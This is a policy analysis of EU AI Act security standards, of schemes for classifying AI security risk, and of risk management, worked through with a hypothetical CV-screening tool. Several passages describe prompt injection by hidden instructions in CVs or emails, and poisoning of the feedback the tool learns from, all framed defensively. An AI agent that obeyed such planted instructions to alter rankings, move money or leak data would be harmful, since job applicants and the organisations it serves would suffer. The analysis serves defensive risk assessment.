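The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, with another year for AI in regulated products. The standards weren't ready. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure, scope and how they fitted together. A year later the Commission told the Ombudsman it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

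In November 2025, the Commission proposed to make the start of the duties depend on whether harmonised standards and other support were available, as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final amendment instead set fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union gave delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities as its reasons. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they would not move if the cybersecurity standard were delayed again.

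The amendment clarifies a grace period that could keep older security designs on sale. If the vendor lawfully sells the CV tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This kind of transition is familiar for hardware, but when a tool learns from feedback and receives regular model updates, somebody will have to decide when a change becomes significant. The vendor also has a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would improve security, because it could lose the exemption.

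Only EN 18286 is known to have completed the whole procedure. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), and its formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication as the first standard supporting the Act. The Commission then cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

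EN 18286 helps the CV vendor only indirectly with security. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC says the standard addresses cybersecurity measures. But EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so it can require a procedure for security testing without specifying how many doctored CVs the tool must withstand.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), an entry in a Lithuanian standards catalogue, lists a public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026, with submission to a formal vote at a later stage. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to legal effect. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would take effect at the end of April 2027, about seven months before the CV vendor's deadline. It may take longer because defences against adversarial examples, unlike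 quality management, are not an established discipline.

According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 that can save time by letting some AI standards skip the separate formal vote if national members approve the draft at the enquiry stage. The members would then have one fewer chance to reject the revised text.

### The dispute over closed drafting

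The people who write these standards will partly decide what "appropriate" security means, and the public can't see who most of them work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice had held, and should therefore be made according to the principles of openness and accountability. It said large technology companies dominated the work and wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes made public.

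The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the public's right to read finished standards doesn't extend to the preparatory papers. It also said that releasing those papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It did not want to copy the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. The European Commission (2025) had earlier pointed out that interested people could apply to take part through their national standards body and thereby read the documents.

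CEN and CENELEC defended their practice in a statement attached to the Commission's reply. Their rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate on them, but every draft goes to public enquiry. Both organisations said they had done more than usual for AI, with a dedicated website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses also have representatives in JTC 21, and the small-business organisation convenes the working group that drafted EN 18286.

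The Commission and the campaigners also disagree about who dominates the committee. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because independents could include consultants with industry clients, which the campaigners wanted disclosed, and a head count is a poor measure of who has the time to write the text. The Commission acknowledged that the organisations representing consumers, workers and small firms struggle with the length and cost of the process.

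The Court had ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but it had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took up this gap in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society, but she made a series of suggestions on transparency. Two days later, her office published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

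The public enquiry partly addresses the complaint, since security researchers could read prEN 18282 and object to a weak requirement. But they could not see whether the committee had considered a stronger one, who had opposed it or why. The Commission's later review can't fully replace that scrutiny, because the Commission checks a standard against the law and has no power to rewrite its technical content. The Ombudsman can't compel a change either, because her suggestions don't bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit.

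## How should an AI system's security risk be classified?

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk based on what they are for, and the security duty in Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Other schemes sort products by their function, evaluations by their rigour, or defences by the strength of the attacker they can stop. The same system can therefore rank high in one scheme and low in another. None of these schemes directly measures how easily an outsider could manipulate an AI system and how much damage would follow, although security specialists have proposed criteria that come closer.

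### The AI Act classifies by purpose

The European Commission's online overview *AI Act* divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The other levels are high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk, which covers the many remaining systems.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways under Article 6 of the Act. The first is if the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside conformity assessment. The second is if its use is on the closed list in Annex III, which covers areas ranging from biometrics and critical infrastructure to employment, law enforcement and migration.

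The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed reading of these rules. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

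The European Commission's only test for Annex III is a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider classifies its own system before selling it, but market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it chose the wrong class to avoid the rules. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose, so the system still falls under Annex III.

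The EU classifies AI systems by purpose because it wanted to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that harm depends heavily on how a system is used. A language model can deprive someone of a livelihood if it ranks job applicants, but probably not if it suggests recipes. The European Commission adds that hiring is the main way into the labour market and that employers have much more power and information than applicants. A closed list also keeps most systems in the eight areas of Annex III outside the high-risk rules.

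The European Union's legislator used similar reasoning in July 2026 to narrow the term "safety component", because it was concerned that the old definition could cover more systems than the risks justified. For example, AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

### Exemptions assume that the system works as intended

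A provider can exempt an Annex III system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

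The exemption is meant for systems that don't materially influence decisions. It doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. The provider must document its reasoning and register the exempt system in an EU database, although the July amendment simplifies registration (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026).

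None of these exemptions applies to the CV tool. The European Commission describes a nearly identical product, which compares CVs with job descriptions and produces a score or a list of the top five candidates. The Commission considers this product high-risk even though recruiters can override the results, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. It would exempt a tool that only extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search.

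This distinction makes sense for fairness, but much less for security. Both tools read documents from strangers and write to a database. An instruction hidden in a CV could make the filing tool record a degree the applicant doesn't have or, if the tool's permissions were too broad, change other applicants' records. The exemption depends on how much the tool influences decisions when it works as intended, but a security assessment also has to consider what the tool could do if someone manipulated it.

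Bezombes and colleagues noted in 2023 that the draft AI Act called for a cybersecurity assessment only after a system had qualified as high-risk. They contrasted this with security practice, in which a team would normally rate impact and likelihood for every system and then decide how much protection each one needs. The final Act keeps the draft's order.

The difference is not necessarily a mistake, because the EU has other laws on software security. But a system that the AI Act doesn't classify as high-risk can still be vulnerable to attack. In an example from critical infrastructure, the draft guidelines explain that an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre can be high-risk because it protects people and the building, while one used solely to detect unauthorised access is not, because the Act distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components. An attacker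 who fooled the second system might gain access to everything the centre stores.

### The Cyber Resilience Act classifies by function

The Cyber Resilience Act nearly reverses that order, since it puts intrusion detection systems in one of its stricter classes. The law covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and sorts them by core function. Most fall into the default category. The law divides "important" products into two classes. Class I includes browsers, password managers and operating systems, and class II includes firewalls and intrusion detection systems. A short list of "critical" products includes smartcards and smart meter gateways.

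A product can be important because other products rely on it for their security, or because someone who compromised it could disrupt many other products or harm many people. The manufacturer determines its product's class. All classes have the same essential security requirements, but how manufacturers must prove they meet them depends on the class. Manufacturers can assess default products themselves. They can assess class I products themselves only if they fully apply suitable standards, common specifications or a certification scheme. Class II products need an outside assessment. The European Commission can require a security certificate for critical products.

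AI has no category of its own here. A smart home voice assistant is a class I product, but a program that screens job applications is not on either list. A product doesn't automatically take on the class of a listed component built into it, so the screening program wouldn't be in class I just because it contained a small browser.

### Assurance levels classify the evaluation

The three assurance levels in the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 indicate how thoroughly somebody has evaluated a product. Bezombes and colleagues explain that the level should be commensurate with the risk of the product's intended use. The law also ties each level to a kind of threat:

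| Level | What the product should withstand | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks | Review of the technical documentation |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | Check for publicly known vulnerabilities, and tests that the security functions work |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks in more depth, plus penetration testing, in which assessors try to break in |

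Each certification scheme specifies the levels it offers, and the provider applies for one of them. Providers can assess themselves only at the basic level, and only if the scheme allows it. The level determines how much confidence a buyer can place in the certificate.

Assurance levels are easy to confuse with the AI Act's risk categories because both use the word "high". A "high-risk" system is one that could do serious harm, while a product with "high" assurance has passed a demanding evaluation. A high-risk system could also have high assurance, and for some uses it probably should.

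### RAND classifies by attacker

Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences could probably stop. The resources below are rough upper limits for an operation at each level:

| Security level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
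|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking organisation on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

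The scheme is voluntary. A developer decides how harmful the theft of its model would be, picks the level that matches the attackers it expects, and adopts the measures that Nevo and colleagues recommend for that level. Google DeepMind did something similar in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which linked dangerous model capabilities to RAND levels.

Ranking attackers by capability is a good way to plan defences against theft, because stopping a group of a hundred thieves requires different measures from stopping one. It is less suited to manipulation of a running system. A job applicant can hide a sentence in a CV to manipulate the system that reads it. This takes a few minutes, costs nothing and requires no access to the model's parameters, so even the weakest attacker on the scale can attempt it.

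### Three cases that strain the classes

Suppose a company sells an office agent that answers customers' emails and pays suppliers' invoices. Neither use is in the AI Act's Annex III, so the agent isn't high-risk if the provider describes its purpose narrowly and consistently. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an installed version would probably be a default product. But anyone can email the agent hidden instructions, and if it followed them it could transfer money or forward confidential messages, so a security team that rated impact and likelihood would put it near the top of its list of risks.

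The agent's legal class could change while its security risk stayed much the same. The European Commission treats linked components, including those of AI agents, as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. If the provider offered the agent for shortlisting job applicants from the same inbox, the agent would become high-risk. If the provider hadn't intended this use and a customer repurposed the agent for it, the customer could take on the provider's duties, according to the Commission. In both cases, the agent might have the same access to email and payments as before.

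The reverse problem is that a system can be high-risk even if it has no network connection. The Commission's examples of high-risk recruitment tools include one that uses cameras and sensors to test the eyesight and reactions of would-be pilots. If an airline ran it on an isolated computer, remote attackers could not reach it, but it would still be high-risk. The AI Act requires only security measures that suit the circumstances, which limits the wasted effort. Some threats would also remain, since somebody could tamper with the model before installation or during an update from a USB stick, and candidates, who have an interest in the result, could try to fool the system through its camera.

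General models are the hardest to classify when their later uses are unknown. The EU avoids part of this problem by regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities and AI systems according to their risks, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* summarises it. Capability is a reasonable basis for deciding how well to guard a model against theft, since developers can test for it before anyone has built a product, but they can't tell from a model's capabilities what a future customer will connect it to.

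The European Commission proposes to classify a commercial general-purpose assistant built on such a model by how its provider presents it. If the provider advertises the assistant for a broad range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose would include them. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers mention recruitment or legal research in their marketing.

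That reading fits the draft's wording. The rule would close an obvious loophole and could put many office agents in the high-risk class. But it would classify them by what their vendors advertise, so two assistants with the same model and permissions could still end up in different classes.

Excluding high-risk uses also affects security. Normally, when a customer turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and tell the customer about known limitations and ways the system fails. The European Union's July amendment waives this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A customer that changed it anyway would have the full security duty but less information about the system's weaknesses.

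### Criteria for security risk itself

Criteria that would handle these cases better already exist, although their authors mostly intended them for choosing defences rather than assigning a legal class.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may then fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

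Meta (2025) extended the idea in *Agents Rule of Two*, which recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Human approval can therefore make the full combination acceptable under Meta's rule, but it has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III of the AI Act.

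The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025), from a non-profit organisation for software security, also covers permissions. It includes the risk of "excessive agency", which can come from giving a language model too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. For instance, the office agent might need to pay invoices from known suppliers but not to add new ones.

A much older model for rating the sensitivity of data is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). It had US federal agencies rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high. Agencies apply these ratings to their information systems whatever the purpose, which is close to the practice that Bezombes and colleagues contrasted with the AI Act. However, the ratings reflect only impact, so a sensitive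 database that nobody outside can reach gets the same rating as an equally sensitive one that takes in email from strangers.

Article 7 of the AI Act contains two further criteria: the number of people a system could harm and how easily anyone could correct or reverse its results. The European Commission uses them when it considers adding uses to Annex III, but providers don't apply them to their own systems. They would be useful for security too. For example, a company can usually restore a deleted calendar entry but may never recover a payment to a fraudster or private data that has leaked.

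The attacker's gain is the least certain of the criteria. The *OWASP Risk Rating Methodology* calls it motive and scores it 1 for little or no reward, 4 for a possible reward and 9 for a high one. The gain is fairly clear when the attacker is a job applicant or a thief seeking an invoice payment, but much harder to estimate for a competitor or a foreign state. It can also rise suddenly when an employer connects a harmless tool to something valuable.

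Adding up scores on all six criteria would be misleading. An agent with no exposure to untrusted input could get a high total from its data and permissions, even though an outsider could not easily influence it. Exposure and permissions are better treated as conditions that determine whether an attack is possible and what it can reach. The other criteria then help judge how bad the outcome would be and how hard attackers are likely to try.

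The AI Act's classification by purpose also has a practical argument in its favour, because purpose is more stable than permissions and an authority can check it by reading the provider's documents. One employer might let the CV tool only read applications, while another lets it edit records and email candidates. A class based on permissions would differ between these two customers and could change whenever either altered a setting. Purpose is therefore a workable way to decide who has legal duties, but the amount of protection should depend on the security criteria, which the provider and the deployer would have to apply together.

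### The CV tool under each scheme

The CV tool has a clear class only under the AI Act. The other entries depend on how the vendor supplies the tool or on choices that the vendor would have to make:

| Scheme | Class of the CV tool | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk | It ranks job applicants |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Default if customers install it, possibly outside the law if it is purely an online service | Recruitment software is not a listed product |
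| Cybersecurity Act | None without an evaluation, but "substantial" would be a sensible target | Many likely attackers have limited skills, and a document review wouldn't reveal whether a hidden instruction works |
| RAND | No fixed level, but SL2 or SL3 would be reasonable | The fine-tuned parameters may reveal personal data, which could interest criminals but probably not a state's best hackers |
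| Meta's Rule of Two | All three properties, so it needs supervision | It reads strangers' CVs, holds private data and can change the database |

If the vendor removed the ranking and kept only the filing function, the tool could qualify for an exemption from the AI Act's high-risk class. The result under Meta's rule would not change, because the tool would still read strangers' documents and write to a database of personal data.

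If the vendor instead kept the ranking but removed the tool's ability to change the database or send anything out, the tool would remain high-risk under the AI Act. Meta's rule would allow it to run without supervision, because it would have only two of Meta's properties. A doctored CV could still push a capable applicant to the bottom of the list. Meta designed its rule to limit what a hijacked agent can reach and do, but an unfair ranking can harm an applicant without any further access if the recruiter believes it.

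## What should a risk management specification require?

The CV tool's legal class gives its vendor a security duty, but the vendor still has to decide which attacks to deal with first and how much remaining risk is too much. Risk management is the process for making those decisions. The AI Act and two European draft standards set out its steps but let the vendor decide what level of risk is acceptable. A useful specification would at least define who makes that decision, how they make it, and when they must make it again.

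### The cycle in Article 9

Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system exists. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, has four steps, which the provider repeats and updates regularly:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
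2. Estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from data on the system's use after sale.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks identified in the first step.

The measures have an order of preference, which the provider must follow. It first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, the CV vendor might remove the tool's ability to edit the applicant database, then scan uploads for hidden text, then warn recruiters that applicants can manipulate the ranking.

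The residual risk after these measures must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 doesn't specify who must make this judgment, but it limits the provider's task to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Skewed feedback from a recruiter is probably within that limit, because the vendor can design checks on feedback, while an unlocked door at the employer's office probably isn't.

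CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard numbered prEN 18228, turns the article into a process with a written plan, a file of records and a review. The provider judges whether the residual risk is acceptable and must set objective criteria for doing so, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two vendors of similar CV tools could therefore both follow the standard and accept very different risks.

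Under the draft's definitions, foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so it can include attacks. Providers must take the "state of the art" into account, but this doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental, so a vendor may not have to adopt an unproven defence against hidden instructions.

### Harm to people and risk to the firm

ISO 31000 is a general framework for managing risk in any organisation, ISO/IEC 27005 deals with information security risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk from AI. Bezombes and colleagues treated ISO 31000 as the overall framework and ETSI's method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks as a more detailed tool that could work within it.

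The ISO standards differ from the Act mainly in whose losses count. Under the standards, an organisation manages risks to its own objectives, sets its own tolerance, and chooses whether to include harm to outsiders. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft, by contrast, explicitly excludes managing risks faced by organisations. It counts damage to property or data only when that damage can affect people's health, safety or rights.

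| Document | Main concern | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 and prEN 18228 | Harm to people's health, safety and rights | The provider, using objective criteria |
| ISO 31000 | Any risk to an organisation's objectives | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 27005 | Risk to an organisation's information | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk to an organisation from AI | The organisation |
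| ETSI TS 102 165-1 | Attacks on a computer or communications system | Whoever applies the method, guided by three bands of risk |

Article 9 doesn't allow the CV vendor to consider only its own losses when deciding whether to filter out hidden instructions, because the applicants who lose interviews bear most of the harm. Suppose the filter costs €30,000 a year, while manipulated rankings cost the vendor €5,000 in complaints. The vendor would save money by leaving the filter out, but that saving alone wouldn't justify doing so under Article 9.

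It is less clear whether vendors may consider cost at all. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to risk acceptability unworkable and supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost-benefit tests. The final Article 9 refers to technical feasibility and "appropriate" measures but contains no explicit cost-benefit test. Vendors will weigh costs anyway, and a specification that ignored this would encourage them to leave cost out of their records.

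The organisational standards are still useful for risks to the vendor itself. If a competitor copied the fine-tuned model, the vendor could lose its business without any applicant being harmed. ISO/IEC 27005 suits that risk better than Article 9 does. The vendor could keep one list of risks and rate each twice, once for harm to people and once for harm to itself.

### Where the cybersecurity draft fits in

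CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, doesn't create a separate risk management system. It provides methods for finding risks specific to AI, which the provider can then consider in its overall process. Four principles govern how to read it:

1. It applies to high-risk AI systems, but providers of other systems can use it too.
2. It complements conventional cybersecurity and doesn't replace requirements on matters such as data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.
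3. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use and justify an alternative.
4. Nobody can eliminate every risk, so the aim is proportionate protection based on evidence.

Clauses 5 to 9 come before the clause on technical measures. Clause 5 covers the overall framework, including how threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate. Clause 6 covers the relevant circumstances, clause 7 covers vulnerabilities specific to AI, and clause 8 covers threats. Clause 9 covers which risks are relevant, how to accept them and how they connect to the system's other risk controls. Only the contents list, introduction, scope and some definitions are free to read, and they show the order of the work but not how much evidence each step requires.

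The order is sensible. "Circumstances" are short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk, while the "environment" is structural and long-term. For the CV tool, the closing day for applications would be a circumstance and the employer's computer network part of the environment. A flood of CVs that are slow to process does far more damage on closing day than a week later, so a vendor that skipped this step could underestimate the damage.

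Excluding conventional cybersecurity is harder to manage, because an attacker can combine conventional methods with ones that target AI. Someone could steal a recruiter's password, which is a conventional attack, and use it to submit false feedback, which is data poisoning. If the vendor's IT department and its AI team kept separate lists of risks, each might assume that the other had dealt with this one.

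The vendor also can't simply copy a cybersecurity rating into its overall process, because the cybersecurity draft links cybersecurity risk with harm to an organisation, while the overall process concerns harm to people.

### A risk register for the CV tool

A risk register is a table of risks, estimates and measures. The one below covers two attacks on the CV tool. All its figures are illustrative.

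Employers use the tool to rank 20,000 CVs a year. Of these, 100 contain hidden instructions, and 10% of the instructions succeed. There is also a 2% chance each year that somebody poisons the recruiters' feedback and affects the ranking of all 20,000 applicants. The vendor considers a filter that would block 80 of the 100 doctored CVs.

| Risk | Expected rankings altered per year | With the filter |
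|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in CVs | 100 × 10% = 10 | 20 × 10% = 2 |
| Poisoned feedback | 2% × 20,000 = 400 | 2% × 20,000 = 400 |
| Total | 410 | 402 |

The filter removes 80% of the first risk but only about 2% of the total risk, because it checks CVs and the feedback arrives through another channel. Without a register, the vendor could easily buy the filter, see it catch dozens of applicants and conclude that its rankings were secure.

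Even the reduction from 10 to 2 may be too optimistic. It assumes the instructions that get past the filter succeed as often as the blocked ones would have, but the applicants who wrote them may also be better at manipulating the model.

The expected figure of 400 also needs care because it is an average that no single year would produce. Poisoning has a 2% chance each year of affecting every applicant, and otherwise affects nobody. Over ten years, the chance of at least one poisoning is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The harms also differ, since a successful hidden instruction may lift one applicant far up the list, while poisoned feedback might move most applicants by only a place or two.

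The vendor could reduce the second risk by ranking the same set of test CVs every month and restoring an earlier model if the results have shifted suspiciously. The chance of an attack would still be 2%. If this check always worked, though, poisoning would affect at most one month's applicants, or about 1,700 people, and the expected figure would fall from 400 to about 33.

### Scoring the attacker

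The 2% is the weakest figure in the register. Few vendors have the records of poisoned feedback needed to calculate a rate, and past rates are a poor guide when attackers learn from each other. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and protocols; Part 1* (TS 102 165-1, 2025) instead estimates likelihood from what an attack would require.

The analyst gives points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. A low total means an easy attack. The analyst then rates the likely attacker's motivation and capability, which together give a threat level. The point total and the threat level determine a likelihood from 1 to 3. Impact is also rated from 1 to 3, and repeated attacks add points up to that maximum. The risk is the likelihood multiplied by the impact. A risk of 1 or 2 is minor, 3 or 4 is major, and 6 or 9 is critical.

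Here is one reasonable way to score the CV tool's two risks, before the vendor adds any measures:

| | Hidden instructions | Poisoned feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 0 | 14 |
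| Threat level | Low (high motivation, very little capability) | Low (low motivation, limited capability) |
| Likelihood | Likely: 3 | Unlikely: 1 |
| Impact | Low, but repeated: 1 + 1 = 2 | High: 3 |
| Risk | 3 × 2 = 6, critical | 1 × 3 = 3, major |

The scores reverse the order of the two risks in the register. Hidden instructions now score twice as high as poisoned feedback, although they alter one-fortieth as many rankings on average. The result also depends on the analyst's judgement. If the analyst rated the saboteur's motivation as medium instead of low, the likelihood of poisoning would rise to 2 and both risks would score 6.

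ETSI's impact scale could also understate harm to applicants. It describes a high impact as one that threatens "a basis of business" and a medium impact as one that affects providers or subscribers. Applicants are neither, so an analyst who relied on these descriptions might give a lost job the lowest score. ETSI does define impact as harm to an asset "or its stakeholders", which would let an analyst count applicants.

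The method includes one paragraph on AI systems. According to it, analysts should break an AI system down into assets, as they would any other system, and consider how likely its behaviour is to change and how a change would affect the risk. This is good advice for a tool that learns from feedback, but the paragraph provides no way to score the change.

### Why risk scores can mislead

ETSI's multiplication works like a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

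The results can be worse than random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent risks tend to be less severe. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common. The CV tool's two risks fit it exactly, since the small manipulations are frequent and the event that affects everyone is rare.

The problem comes from treating ranks as quantities. A successful hidden instruction alters one ranking and a successful poisoning affects 20,000, but their impact scores are 2 and 3. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an example from IT security in which two scenarios with the same score differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. People also make mistakes when they draw the grid. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reported that most papers examined in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, so some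 red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people read matrices in two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. The first showed members of the British public two hypothetical flood risks, either in one of three matrix designs or in a short text. Matrices weren't always better than text. According to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet about the study, people using one common design got 7 of 18 comparisons right, while those using another got 11. Security specialists might do better, but many people who fill in a matrix for compliance do so only occasionally.

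*Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount. These solve part of the problem. If each step is a factor of ten, the vendor can add exponents instead of multiplying ranks. Ten successful hidden instructions a year (10¹), each affecting one ranking (10⁰), score 1 + 0 = 1. A 2% yearly chance (roughly 10⁻²) of affecting 20,000 people (roughly 10⁴) scores −2 + 4 = 2. This rough calculation correctly ranks the second risk higher. Sutherland and colleagues also found that people understood these scales better with labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with 1 to 5.

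Other critics want to abandon matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) finds flaws at every stage of their use and recommends quantitative methods. It was written by people developing such a method, and it acknowledges that quantitative methods have problems too, such as missing factors and feedback that arrives too late to show whether an estimate was right. Cox, more moderately, recommended using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. For the CV tool, a matrix is adequate for sorting a long list of risks, but the vendor shouldn't use it to decide where to spend money.

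### Deciding without good probabilities

A vendor can often make a sound decision without a precise probability. Suppose it believes only that the yearly chance of poisoned feedback is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected number of altered rankings is then between 20 and 1,000, and even 20 is more than the 10 expected from hidden instructions. The two risks would be equal only if the chance of poisoning were 0.05%, or once in 2,000 years. So the vendor doesn't need to know whether 2% is right to see that it should work on the feedback channel.

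Ranges also show what could change the decision. If a trick for manipulating the tool spread online, 2,000 applicants might try it and half might succeed. Hidden instructions would then alter 1,000 rankings a year, as many as the highest estimate for poisoning.

Scenarios help find risks missing from the register. The vendor could trace the misuse of a recruiter's stolen account from the first false rating to the next model update, and ask at each step who would notice. This might reveal that nobody reviews feedback before the model learns from it, though it doesn't estimate how likely the attack is.

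Attacker-based scores remain useful for attacks that have no history, especially for tracking change. Suppose a new AI tool let an unskilled person poison the feedback in a week. The points for time would fall from 4 to 1 and those for expertise from 3 to 0, lowering the total from 14 to 8. On ETSI's tables, the likelihood would rise from 1 to 3 and the risk from 3 to 9, even though the vendor had changed nothing. In its method for assessing whole sectors, ENISA also uses the difficulty of an attack to select levels of security and assurance.

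ETSI recognises that its points can understate slow-moving threats, so it adds a separate test. Let X be the time an asset must stay secure, Y the time needed to replace its protection, T the time needed to trust the replacement, and Z the time attackers need to break the current protection. If X + Y + T > Z, the risk is critical whatever the scores. ETSI took this test from work on quantum computers and encryption, but it also suits personal data inside a model. If applicants' data must stay private for ten years, replacing and checking the model's protection takes one year, and attackers might learn to extract the data in five years, then 11 > 5 and the vendor should act now. The five-year estimate is still a guess, but the vendor has to state it openly.

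### What the specification has to fix

A risk management specification should first require acceptance criteria, and their form can matter as much as their level. Suppose the CV vendor accepts any risk that alters fewer than 50 rankings a year on average. Hidden instructions would pass without a filter, and poisoned feedback would pass with the monthly check, at 33 rankings a year. If the vendor also ruled out any single incident affecting more than 1,000 people, the monthly check would fail, because one incident could affect about 1,700 people. A check every two weeks would limit that number to about 770 and pass.

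A general standard can't easily set these numbers, because a wrong ranking and a wrong medical diagnosis aren't comparable. But it can require limits on both the average and the worst incident. It can also require vendors to treat fundamental rights separately, since an attack that ranks 100 women lower because they are women is worse than one that shuffles 100 applicants at random. The vendor should have to set its criteria before it estimates the risks. Otherwise it could choose a limit just above its own estimate. The European Commission's text of Article 9 already requires this for testing, which must use metrics and thresholds defined in advance.

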